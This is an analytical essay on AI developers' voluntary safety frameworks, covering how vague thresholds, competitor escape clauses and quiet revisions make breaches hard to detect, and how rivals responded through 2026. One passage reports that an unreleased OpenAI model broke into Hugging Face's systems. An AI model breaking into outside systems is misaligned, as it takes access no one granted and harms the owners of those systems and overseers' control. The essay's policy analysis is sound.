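For a rival, the most important finding is that the commitments are vague. Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict from them what a company will decide, or to determine later whether it kept its word. Eight of the twelve companies give almost no numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Many refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra help that a model gives to someone building a weapon, without explaining how much help is meaningful. No company sets a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

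Under one definition in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an AI has a Critical capability if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and keeps up this pace for several months. A competitor could roughly check this against OpenAI's releases, but it would not know how much of the speed came from AI.

Companies are clearer about how they will make decisions than about what they will decide. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. None scored above 50% for committing to halt development if their safeguards prove inadequate. xAI, for instance, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Since xAI decides what is unjustifiable, a rival can't tell from this whether the company would ever shut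 a system down.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. G42, for example, promises annual external audits, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that smaller developers may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company that never expects to build the most dangerous models gives up little by promising to stop before that point. Its strong wording should therefore reassure a rival less than the same wording from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

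The easiest breach to detect is a failure to publish. When SaferAI chose its sample, six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the frameworks they had promised at the Seoul summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, but they hadn't promised one.

### Which promises to the White House left evidence

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* uses a different method, starting with a promise and looking for evidence that the company kept it. It divides the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applies them to 16 companies. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for instance, a company had to identify such a team and indicate that the team had adequate resources or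 the authority to act.

Two researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole group then discussed the rest. Two people answering by coin flip would agree on about half the questions, so 75.6% is modest agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments. If two people with the same rubric disagree on one question in four, a company and its rival could also sincerely disagree about whether the company has kept a promise.

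OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, with evidence for 25 of the 30 points. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, with evidence for four, though it had signed a year after the first companies. The average was about 53%. Scores varied even more between individual promises than between companies.

| What the company promised to do | Companies with evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report its models' capabilities | 16 |
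| Report inappropriate uses of its models | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information about risks through a forum | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, and the researchers attribute this to market forces. A developer with no interest in safety would have done the same to attract customers, so keeping this promise is not evidence that a company is careful.

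Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average cannot be above 20.8%.) The next lowest average, 34.4%, was for encouraging outsiders to report weaknesses, for example by paying rewards. Half the companies showed no evidence of doing so.

These two low scores support different conclusions. A company might protect its weights well and say little about it, because a detailed description could help a thief. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so if researchers can't find one, it probably doesn't exist or attracts few reports. A rival should therefore treat silence as evidence of inaction mainly when a company doing the work would want to publicize it.

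High scores can also mislead. The average score for watermarking, which covers ways to mark or identify AI-generated images and sound, was 92.2%, but half the companies received credit because they made no models that generate either. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did other things that undermined those steps. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with organizations that fight child abuse, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some of that abuse.

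The study does not show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before the companies made them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the first group was already doing more of what the White House asked. If so, a competitor can learn something about those companies' practices from their scores, but not whether they would keep a promise that required them to change.

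### When a company rewrites its promise

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams will test its safeguards | xAI may give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
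| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with double the 2020–2024 rate as an example | A "substantial" acceleration from historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety arguments through further testing and revised threat models | It may update them if it considers this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee the framework | An "appropriate governance function" oversees it |

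Each change makes a breach harder to identify. Someone with access to Google DeepMind's data could check whether AI had doubled the speed of research, but two honest inspectors could disagree about whether an acceleration was substantial.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may loosen its text without becoming less careful in practice. It may even be improving its procedures while shortening the document, or correcting a threshold it had set badly. Neither company explained these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether they corrected mistakes or weakened the commitments.

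The timing of xAI's revision gives more reason for suspicion. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skill, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI broke no final commitment. But a rival that had planned around the draft would have learned that xAI could remove a threshold after building a model that exceeded it.

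Companies have changed several frameworks since SaferAI graded them. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 after publishing its reasons. OpenAI's score is for a framework that OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on its legal duties. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August. The scores are therefore best read as describing what companies had promised by 2025.

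### Why developers wrote escape clauses

A competitor clause is a passage that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. These clauses are almost as old as the frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea behind the first frameworks, recommended such clauses in a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment. He worried that careful developers would keep their promises while careless ones rushed ahead and ended up with the most powerful AI.

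Karnofsky suggested a clause letting a developer abandon its commitments if someone who did not observe them was close to building more capable models. He referred readers to METR for more detailed wording. At the time, he expected the next generation of leading models to come from a few companies interested in such commitments, so he hoped nobody would need the clause soon.

That expectation is no longer very reassuring, because the leading American companies are now so close together that one is almost always about to overtake another. If any of them stopped observing the commitments, the others could invoke Karnofsky's clause almost at once. Chinese developers are further behind, but if they count as "close", an American company could already abandon its promises.

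The clauses companies adopted have different triggers. The table uses the versions SaferAI graded and adds OpenAI's summary of its clause.

| Company | What loosens the standard | Who decides | What the company undertakes to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | That it is making an adjustment |
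| Anthropic (policy of May 2025, since replaced) | Another developer reaches dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Summaries of its evaluations |
| Google DeepMind | No particular event: it may justify a release by the small risk it adds to that from competitors' models | An "appropriate governance function" | It aims to inform governments of serious dangers but does not promise to publish test results |
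| Meta | No particular event: its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | A leadership team | General documentation of its models |

OpenAI and Anthropic treat a competitor's carelessness as an emergency that might justify an exception, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta compare themselves with competitors as part of their ordinary risk assessments. Under Meta's rule, a dangerous capability might never trigger the strictest response if another company had released the same capability first. Meta would be following its normal procedure, so rivals would not see an exception.

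In all four cases, the company itself judges whether a rival's safeguards are weaker. It does not have to persuade an outsider, even though it could gain commercially from concluding that they are.

### Honesty or advance notice

A competitor clause makes a framework more believable in one respect, because a developer that states its conditions gives rivals a more accurate idea of what it will do. Few readers would expect a company to hold back indefinitely while others released similar models, so an unconditional promise to do so would probably be false. Stelling and colleagues cite a related argument by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors took fewer precautions.

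The clause may also discourage rivals from releasing models without safeguards. Suppose a rival would gain 30 from such a release if OpenAI kept its own safeguards, but only 5 if OpenAI then loosened them and caught up. If the rival would also lose 10 through lost customers and legal trouble, it would release the model only if it expected OpenAI to keep its safeguards.

Critics focus on what happens if deterrence fails. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the clause when OpenAI published its revised framework. A safety promise matters most when a less careful competitor is about to take the lead, which is when the clause lets a company weaken it. A careless rival could also infer from the clause that if it released its own system, everyone else would then be free to follow.

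Such clauses can also spread carelessness from one company to many. If five developers require safeguards rated 80 out of 100 and a sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 20, each of the five could lower its requirement to 25 and still be more careful than the sixth. If each of the five adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each may sincerely regard its own contribution as small, even though together they add ten points.

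A company could also start the same process by misjudging whether a competitor has comparable safeguards. No company gives numerical standards for its protections against misuse, and SaferAI found many of the descriptions too general to evaluate. A careful developer that publishes little could therefore look careless to its rivals, and they might loosen their own rules in response.

Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly rivals can see one another's safeguards and how far they would loosen their own. A clause that allowed a small, temporary adjustment after an outside investigation would keep most of the deterrent with less danger of a spiral, but none of the four companies wrote one.

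### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed of the four. As summarized in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", but it must first meet several conditions.

| Part of the clause | What it rules out | What it leaves open | What would show a breach |
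|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system | Loosening the rules merely because sales are falling | Which developers count and who assesses their systems | OpenAI loosens its rules and cannot name such a system |
| The system lacks comparable safeguards | Loosening them in response to an equally careful rival | How similar the safeguards must be | OpenAI knew that the rival's safeguards were as strong as its own |
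| OpenAI "rigorously" confirms that the risk has changed | Acting on a rumour | How much evidence is enough | Internal records show that it acted first and checked later |
| It publicly acknowledges the adjustment | A secret change | How much detail it gives | An employee or inspector finds an adjustment that it never announced |
| The adjustment does not "meaningfully" raise the overall risk of severe harm | A change that OpenAI itself considers seriously dangerous | How large an increase is meaningful | Its own assessment predicted a large increase |
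| Its safeguards remain more protective | Sinking to the rival's level | How much more protective they must be | Outside tests find its safeguards weaker than the rival's |

An outsider could check the last condition, at least in part, by trying the same attacks on both companies' models. The others depend mostly on what OpenAI knew and when, so proving a breach would require internal records or employee testimony.

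The public acknowledgement is the most useful part for competitors. If they trust OpenAI to make it, they can infer from its silence that the original requirements still apply. They would also learn of any change early enough to challenge OpenAI's view of the rival. If a company could loosen its rules quietly, its competitors wouldn't know whether it had, and they might prepare as if it had.

But announcing an adjustment could speed up the race, because every developer with a similar clause would learn from OpenAI that two companies were now operating with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's summary of the clause also includes no provision for restoring the old standard once the careless rival improves.

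From this reading, a rival could predict that OpenAI probably won't admit to loosening its rules for ordinary commercial reasons, because the clause does not allow such changes. After a reckless release by a competitor, OpenAI might loosen its rules or leave them alone, and the text offers little help in predicting which. The rival would learn more from OpenAI's past responses to such releases and from the size of the market OpenAI stood to lose.

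### Conduct that the text does not reveal

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI specifies the safeguards itself, so the halt need last only as long as that takes, although it sounds firmer than the competitor clause. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, about the 2025 version, observed that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

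The rule was first tested in August 2026, when OpenAI reported that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached it and described stronger safeguards. Rivals could see from this that the threshold had some effect on the company's conduct. But to establish whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, an investigator would need to know more than the announcement date, including when Astra reached the threshold, when OpenAI finished specifying the safeguards and whether any development took place in between.

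A company can also reorganize the people who carry out a policy without changing the text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed. A reader of the framework could not have told who was right.

A company's published commitments sometimes make it look less careful than it is. OpenAI tightened its procedures after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its November statement, OpenAI described training its leading models without live internet access and monitoring every internal use in which a model has access to tools. It also reported holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Someone who relied on the April 2025 framework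 would have missed all of this. But these are OpenAI's own descriptions, and a rival can't inspect its training systems to confirm them.

Other gaps become public only because the company admits them. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found shortfalls besides the missed deadline. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as using the best of several attempts. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses created minimal risk and decided it needed better compliance tracking and "more flexibility" in its policies. A score based only on the new policy would reflect neither the company's candour about its lapses nor its decision to loosen some of the requirements it had missed.

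Publishing the criteria will also make future scores harder to interpret, especially if scores rise faster than outside evidence of safer conduct. Stelling and colleagues suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, which a company could follow to manage risk better or only to raise its score. It could reach 54% by borrowing the best passages from other frameworks, without hiring a safety researcher or delaying a model.

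### What happened when chemical companies made promises

The chemical industry is a rare case where researchers could compare voluntary promises with measured results. Its American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies promised to follow codes of good practice in areas such as pollution and plant safety, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for companies that failed to do so.

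In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the program with other chemical companies over roughly a decade. They used the reports of toxic releases that American law already required from factories, adjusting for the chemicals' toxicity and the factories' size. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

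If dirtier companies are more likely to join a programme, membership should make an observer slightly more suspicious of a company. Suppose 80% of dirty companies and 60% of clean ones joined. An observer who gave a company a 50% chance of being clean should lower that to 43% after learning that it joined. The dirty companies had more to gain from looking responsible, and without sanctions, joining required little of them.

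King and Lenox did not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have improved slowly for other reasons. The companies' promises also covered more than emissions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that companies that sign a code will behave better than those that do not.

AI companies with detailed frameworks are not necessarily less careful than the others. Several of them adopted their policies before any law required it, and they may have had better motives than the chemical companies. Finding out would require something like the emissions register, with comparable figures from developers with strong and weak frameworks for the years before and after they adopted them. Security breaches, or the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards in identical outside tests, would be reasonable first measures.

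## Whether companies have responded to one another's commitments

There is no public register of AI developers' conduct like the reports of toxic releases, which let researchers compare chemical companies before and after a promise. The evidence comes from a few episodes in which one company held something back or published a commitment and its rivals then acted. In nearly all of them, the rivals also had other reasons to act.

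### A chatbot held back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it at the time. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company preferred to use the model for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT before then, on 30 November 2022.

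CSET discussed Anthropic's delay in its 2023 report on costly signals, which Helen Toner co-wrote while she sat on OpenAI's board. The report said Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur, according to a sentence quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. It treated the delay as an installment cost. The delay did set Anthropic back. The company spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters story in Daily Sabah.

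Anthropic published its explanation in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had instead heard a rumour in November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately ordered staff to speed up a competing product, and they launched ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI officials had at one point considered releasing it alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rumour may have brought the launch forward by three or four months.

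If this account is right, OpenAI learned what Anthropic could do without learning that Anthropic meant to wait. If Altman had known that Claude would not be released yet, he might have kept to a slower schedule, or he might have hurried anyway to be first. OpenAI already had a "super-assistant" and a chat interface in development, so it would probably have released something similar before long. The sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier. Still, people inside OpenAI described why Altman acted, and outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of a rival's motives.

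The delay was also an unclear guide to what Anthropic would do later. In the same 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. A rival could have concluded that Anthropic would always stay slightly behind. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff this impression. It also alleges that Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. These are one critic's allegations, but a competitor that had planned on Anthropic staying behind would have been badly wrong by 2024.

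### The argument over the CSET paper

Futurism, citing an email seen by the *New York Times*, reports that Altman reprimanded Toner over the paper and told her it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. According to the *New Yorker*, as summarized by The Decoder, Altman then spoke to directors one by one about replacing her. When the directors compared these conversations, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of their views. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not to manipulating anyone.

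OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned four and a half days later, and Toner lost her seat. Axios (2023) called the paper one source of tension between Altman and the board, so the paper cannot explain the whole crisis.

Altman was reportedly worried that a regulator would read an unfavourable comparison written by one of his own directors. The email gives little indication of whether he believed that Anthropic was sincere. A company's restraint can therefore put pressure on a rival even if the rival learns nothing from it, because other people judge the rival against it. In this case the pressure led to a fight over the comparison, and the accounts describe no change in how OpenAI released its models.

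### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It later claimed that the policy had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs "within a few months". Governments were also asking for such policies at the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic says it plans public commitments tied to capability thresholds |
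| July 2023 | The first companies agree to the White House's list of measures |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| October 2023 | Leading companies publish safety policies at the British government's request, and OpenAI says it is working on a framework |
| November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework |
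| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, where companies promise to write one |

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's September policy, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after that policy. Google DeepMind's timing fits the Seoul summit better than it fits a reaction to Anthropic. OpenAI's timing is harder to interpret because its framework followed both Anthropic's policy and the British request.

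The British request may have been influenced by Anthropic. The government's guidance for the Bletchley summit began with "responsible capability scaling", a phrase close to the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published a few weeks earlier. But the government and Anthropic could both have taken the idea from METR and Holden Karnofsky, who pitched it to companies in 2023. A shared source would make the companies' frameworks look alike even if no company had copied another.

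Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they count eleven that have adopted similar ones. Anthropic also announced its plan in a March statement, before the White House or the British government had obtained any commitments, which supports its claim to have led.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which faced less government pressure and had promised nothing at Seoul, could read Anthropic's policy as easily as Google could, but they had no framework when SaferAI chose its sample. Most of the companies that had made the promise had one. This suggests that Anthropic's example was not enough by itself to make companies publish frameworks. The comparison is weak, though, because Chinese companies also have different customers and laws, and Zhipu AI had published nothing despite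 its promise.

Amodei believes that competition for staff spreads good practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes him as saying that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes the method but points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care. Either way, the rival is responding to the labour market and can copy the practice without trusting Anthropic any more than before.

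California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks, and Anthropic believes its policy helped inform such rules. Karnofsky has observed that officials find it much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them has tried. If so, a voluntary commitment may affect rivals most strongly when a legislature makes it an obligation for all of them, though that can take years.

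Rivals may have copied some conduct as well as the documents. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards. These include classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says some companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Classifiers cost money to run and annoy customers when they block harmless requests, so they are better evidence of care than a published policy. But competing models were approaching the same capabilities at about the same time, and a developer worried about biological weapons might have built classifiers without Anthropic's example.

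### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. The table summarizes the main changes that Williams and Freund describe.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks too high for the available safeguards | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current capabilities | Set out for the next level only |
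| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A requirement for Anthropic at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| A competitor with more effective safeguards | No general promise to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable |
| Reporting on risk | Mainly model by model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

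Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The earlier policy presented both as Anthropic's own commitments, although its competitor clause let the company loosen them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements it could lower if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

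The two policies resemble two copying strategies in the AI race experiment, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe, although Anthropic keeps its present safeguards. If every developer waited for the others to adopt stronger safeguards first, none would adopt them.

Anthropic says the old approach had become unworkable partly because its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, and longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models are available. The company also found little interest in Washington in safety rules and concluded that no developer could meet some of the higher security requirements alone. It cites RAND, a research institute, which considers protection against the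 most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) reports another possible explanation for the revision, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over whether the military could use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company spokeswoman said the two were unrelated. Karnofsky, who led the revision, says he began pushing for it in February 2025. That year of preparation makes it unlikely that the dispute caused the revision, though the dispute could have affected when Anthropic published it.

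Karnofsky has also responded to the charge that the revision invites a race to the bottom. He does not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, so he sees little harm in saying so. He thinks rivals would have learned a worse lesson if Anthropic had kept the promise until it became inconvenient and then dropped it. He expects some companies close behind the leaders to treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity, and he thinks the pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

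Karnofsky describes a drawback of the old promise that rivals could not see. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, and he felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that its models fell short of it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but the pressure shows how a strict promise can make a company's other statements less reliable. A competitor reading an old system card should have been slightly suspicious of any finding that allowed Anthropic to continue.

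### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. The first version allowed an exception in response to careless rivals only in an extreme emergency, and the second version broadened that exception. Even so, many readers took the policy as a binding promise to stop if the company could not make its models safe. Karnofsky accepts that this impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

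Critics were harsher. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute says in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* that all the laboratories give in to their incentives, and that Anthropic is perhaps the most striking case because it always talked so much about safety.

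Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used its competitor clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They also value the new reports for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally, since these could be dangerous before any release.

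They still see a loss, because an actual pause would have shown other companies and governments that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have prompted them to act together. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which the company admits that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They would have liked firmer promises that placed little burden on the company, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

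Rivals that had read the exceptions to Anthropic's earlier pause commitment learned little from the revision about how the company was likely to behave, while those that had expected an unconditional pause had more to reconsider, including how literally to take its new promises. Both could still learn something from Anthropic's decision to publish its reasons. The company could have kept its attractive promise for longer, since it had not yet had to decide whether to pause a model.

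### What rivals did after the revision

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. There is little evidence that this has happened. xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their frameworks in 2025, before the revision. OpenAI still stood by its 2025 framework three months after the revision. It began rewriting the framework in August, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a more obvious cause than Anthropic's revision.

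Some companies may have copied the more demanding part of Anthropic's revision, the risk reports. By the end of 2026, Zvi was praising risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google for revealing embarrassing or alarming facts. But California and the European Union require reports with much the same content, as Williams and Freund note, so OpenAI and Google had reason to write them whatever Anthropic did.

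OpenAI responded much faster to a different limit Anthropic had set for itself. After Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of Claude, the Defense Department cut its use of the model and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily. In March, Amodei accused Altman of using the dispute to help OpenAI, Daily Sabah reports. OpenAI had probably been negotiating before that day, so the refusal may explain why it had the chance to make a deal better than why it wanted one. Anthropic gave something up and a competitor took it, as Karnofsky feared would happen to a company that paused.

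### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. Alongside it, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026). Altman responded to Anthropic's promise the same day by pledging that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators work inside the company.

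Other rivals committed to less. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to a model that Meta had delayed over safety and security concerns. Demis Hassabis had said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but his company kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

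Those releases do not prove that Google ignored Amodei. It may have finished training the models before September, and companies often need months to prepare a release. Any effect on Google would appear first in its plans for later models, which outsiders can't see.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. Between those dates, it also signed the White House accord on safety audits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi notes that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He judges the agreements valuable but weaker than the pledge.

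The pledge, the accord, or both could have led to the agreements. If the other developers that signed the accord soon give evaluators similar access, the accord is the simpler explanation. If only OpenAI and Anthropic do so, Altman's wish to match Amodei becomes a more likely explanation.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which looks like the kind of restraint Amodei had asked for, but the company had its own reasons to be cautious after the Hugging Face incident. It had already paused some training in August, before Amodei's essay appeared.

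### Anthropic's delay and the first replies

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. The policy the company had adopted in February did not require this, so dropping the promise to pause had not ruled out a shorter delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would recover some of the lost time.

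A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. The timing suggests they wanted to join the same debate, though they had probably been working on such a detailed proposal before that day. OpenAI also gives up less by proposing a limit for everyone than it would by accepting a delay of its own, because the limit would constrain it only if someone adopted the proposal.

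Freedom Bunker quotes a commentator who contrasted Amodei's appeal with Google's apparent progress towards AI that builds its own successors. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of this. His statement and the release of Google's four models both came before Anthropic announced the delay, so they show that Google was moving quickly but not how it responded.

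By early December, only a few days had passed. A competitor that wanted to exploit the delay could move staff or computing power immediately, but the public might not notice until it released a model in the spring. One that wanted to match Anthropic would have more reason to say so at once, so the first visible responses may make rivals look more cooperative than they are.

### Marketing, hype and rules for rivals

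One self-interested explanation critics offer for Anthropic's conduct is that it appeals to investors. Researchers at Fudan University interpreted an earlier essay by Amodei, which listed state laws Anthropic had supported, as an attempt to show investors that the company was ahead on compliance. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI followed a week later, so both had potential shareholders to impress in September. This explanation also fits Altman's pledge. He may have worried less about evaluators than about letting Amodei look like the only responsible chief executive.

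A wish to attract investors explains the November announcement less well, because Anthropic had already raised $81.3 billion in its share sale on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. If he had wanted to attract buyers, he could have published the essay before the sale. He may still care about the share price, which rose on the day of the announcement, and a reputation for safety may also attract customers.

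The investor explanation accounts less well for Anthropic's decision in 2022 to keep Claude private, which meant giving up the publicity that ChatGPT later received. A company concerned mainly with its image would have had reason to announce that it was holding back a powerful chatbot. Anthropic explained the decision only afterwards, although it may have had other reasons to wait, such as doubts about whether the product was ready.

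A second criticism is that Anthropic exaggerates danger to make its models sound powerful. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* includes the accusation that the company's warnings about its own AI are "pure hype". The warnings about Claude Mythos Preview had some substance. Anthropic says that it and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of the worst kind in important software. Mozilla reportedly fixed 271 problems in Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model. These numbers come from Anthropic, but Mozilla could have disputed the Firefox figure.

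These results do not show why Anthropic gave the warning, since an accurate warning can also be good advertising. An industry source quoted in the same article feared that the company's voluntary programme of giving defenders early access would become a standard for everyone. Anthropic also thinks that rivals may have to follow, but it welcomes the prospect, which is close to what it calls a race to the top.

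The third charge is that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from smaller competitors. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says that established laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and "close the club" behind them. He also objects that Amodei ignores how anyone would control the officials with the power to stop an AI.

Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between training an advanced model and using it to help build the next one. The delay would be the same for every company the rule covered, but audits and legal advice would take a larger share of a small company's budget. A start-up that only builds products on other companies' models would have little to fear from a rule for frontier laboratories, though one that hoped to become a frontier laboratory would have more to fear.

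Other parts of the proposal do not fit this charge well. Zvi reports that Amodei opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they complied with AI legislation. A company mainly seeking protection would probably ask for a single national rule and immunity for those that follow it. Amodei also supports three bills meant to restrain Chinese AI development, which would help Anthropic commercially and serve his stated aim of keeping democracies ahead.

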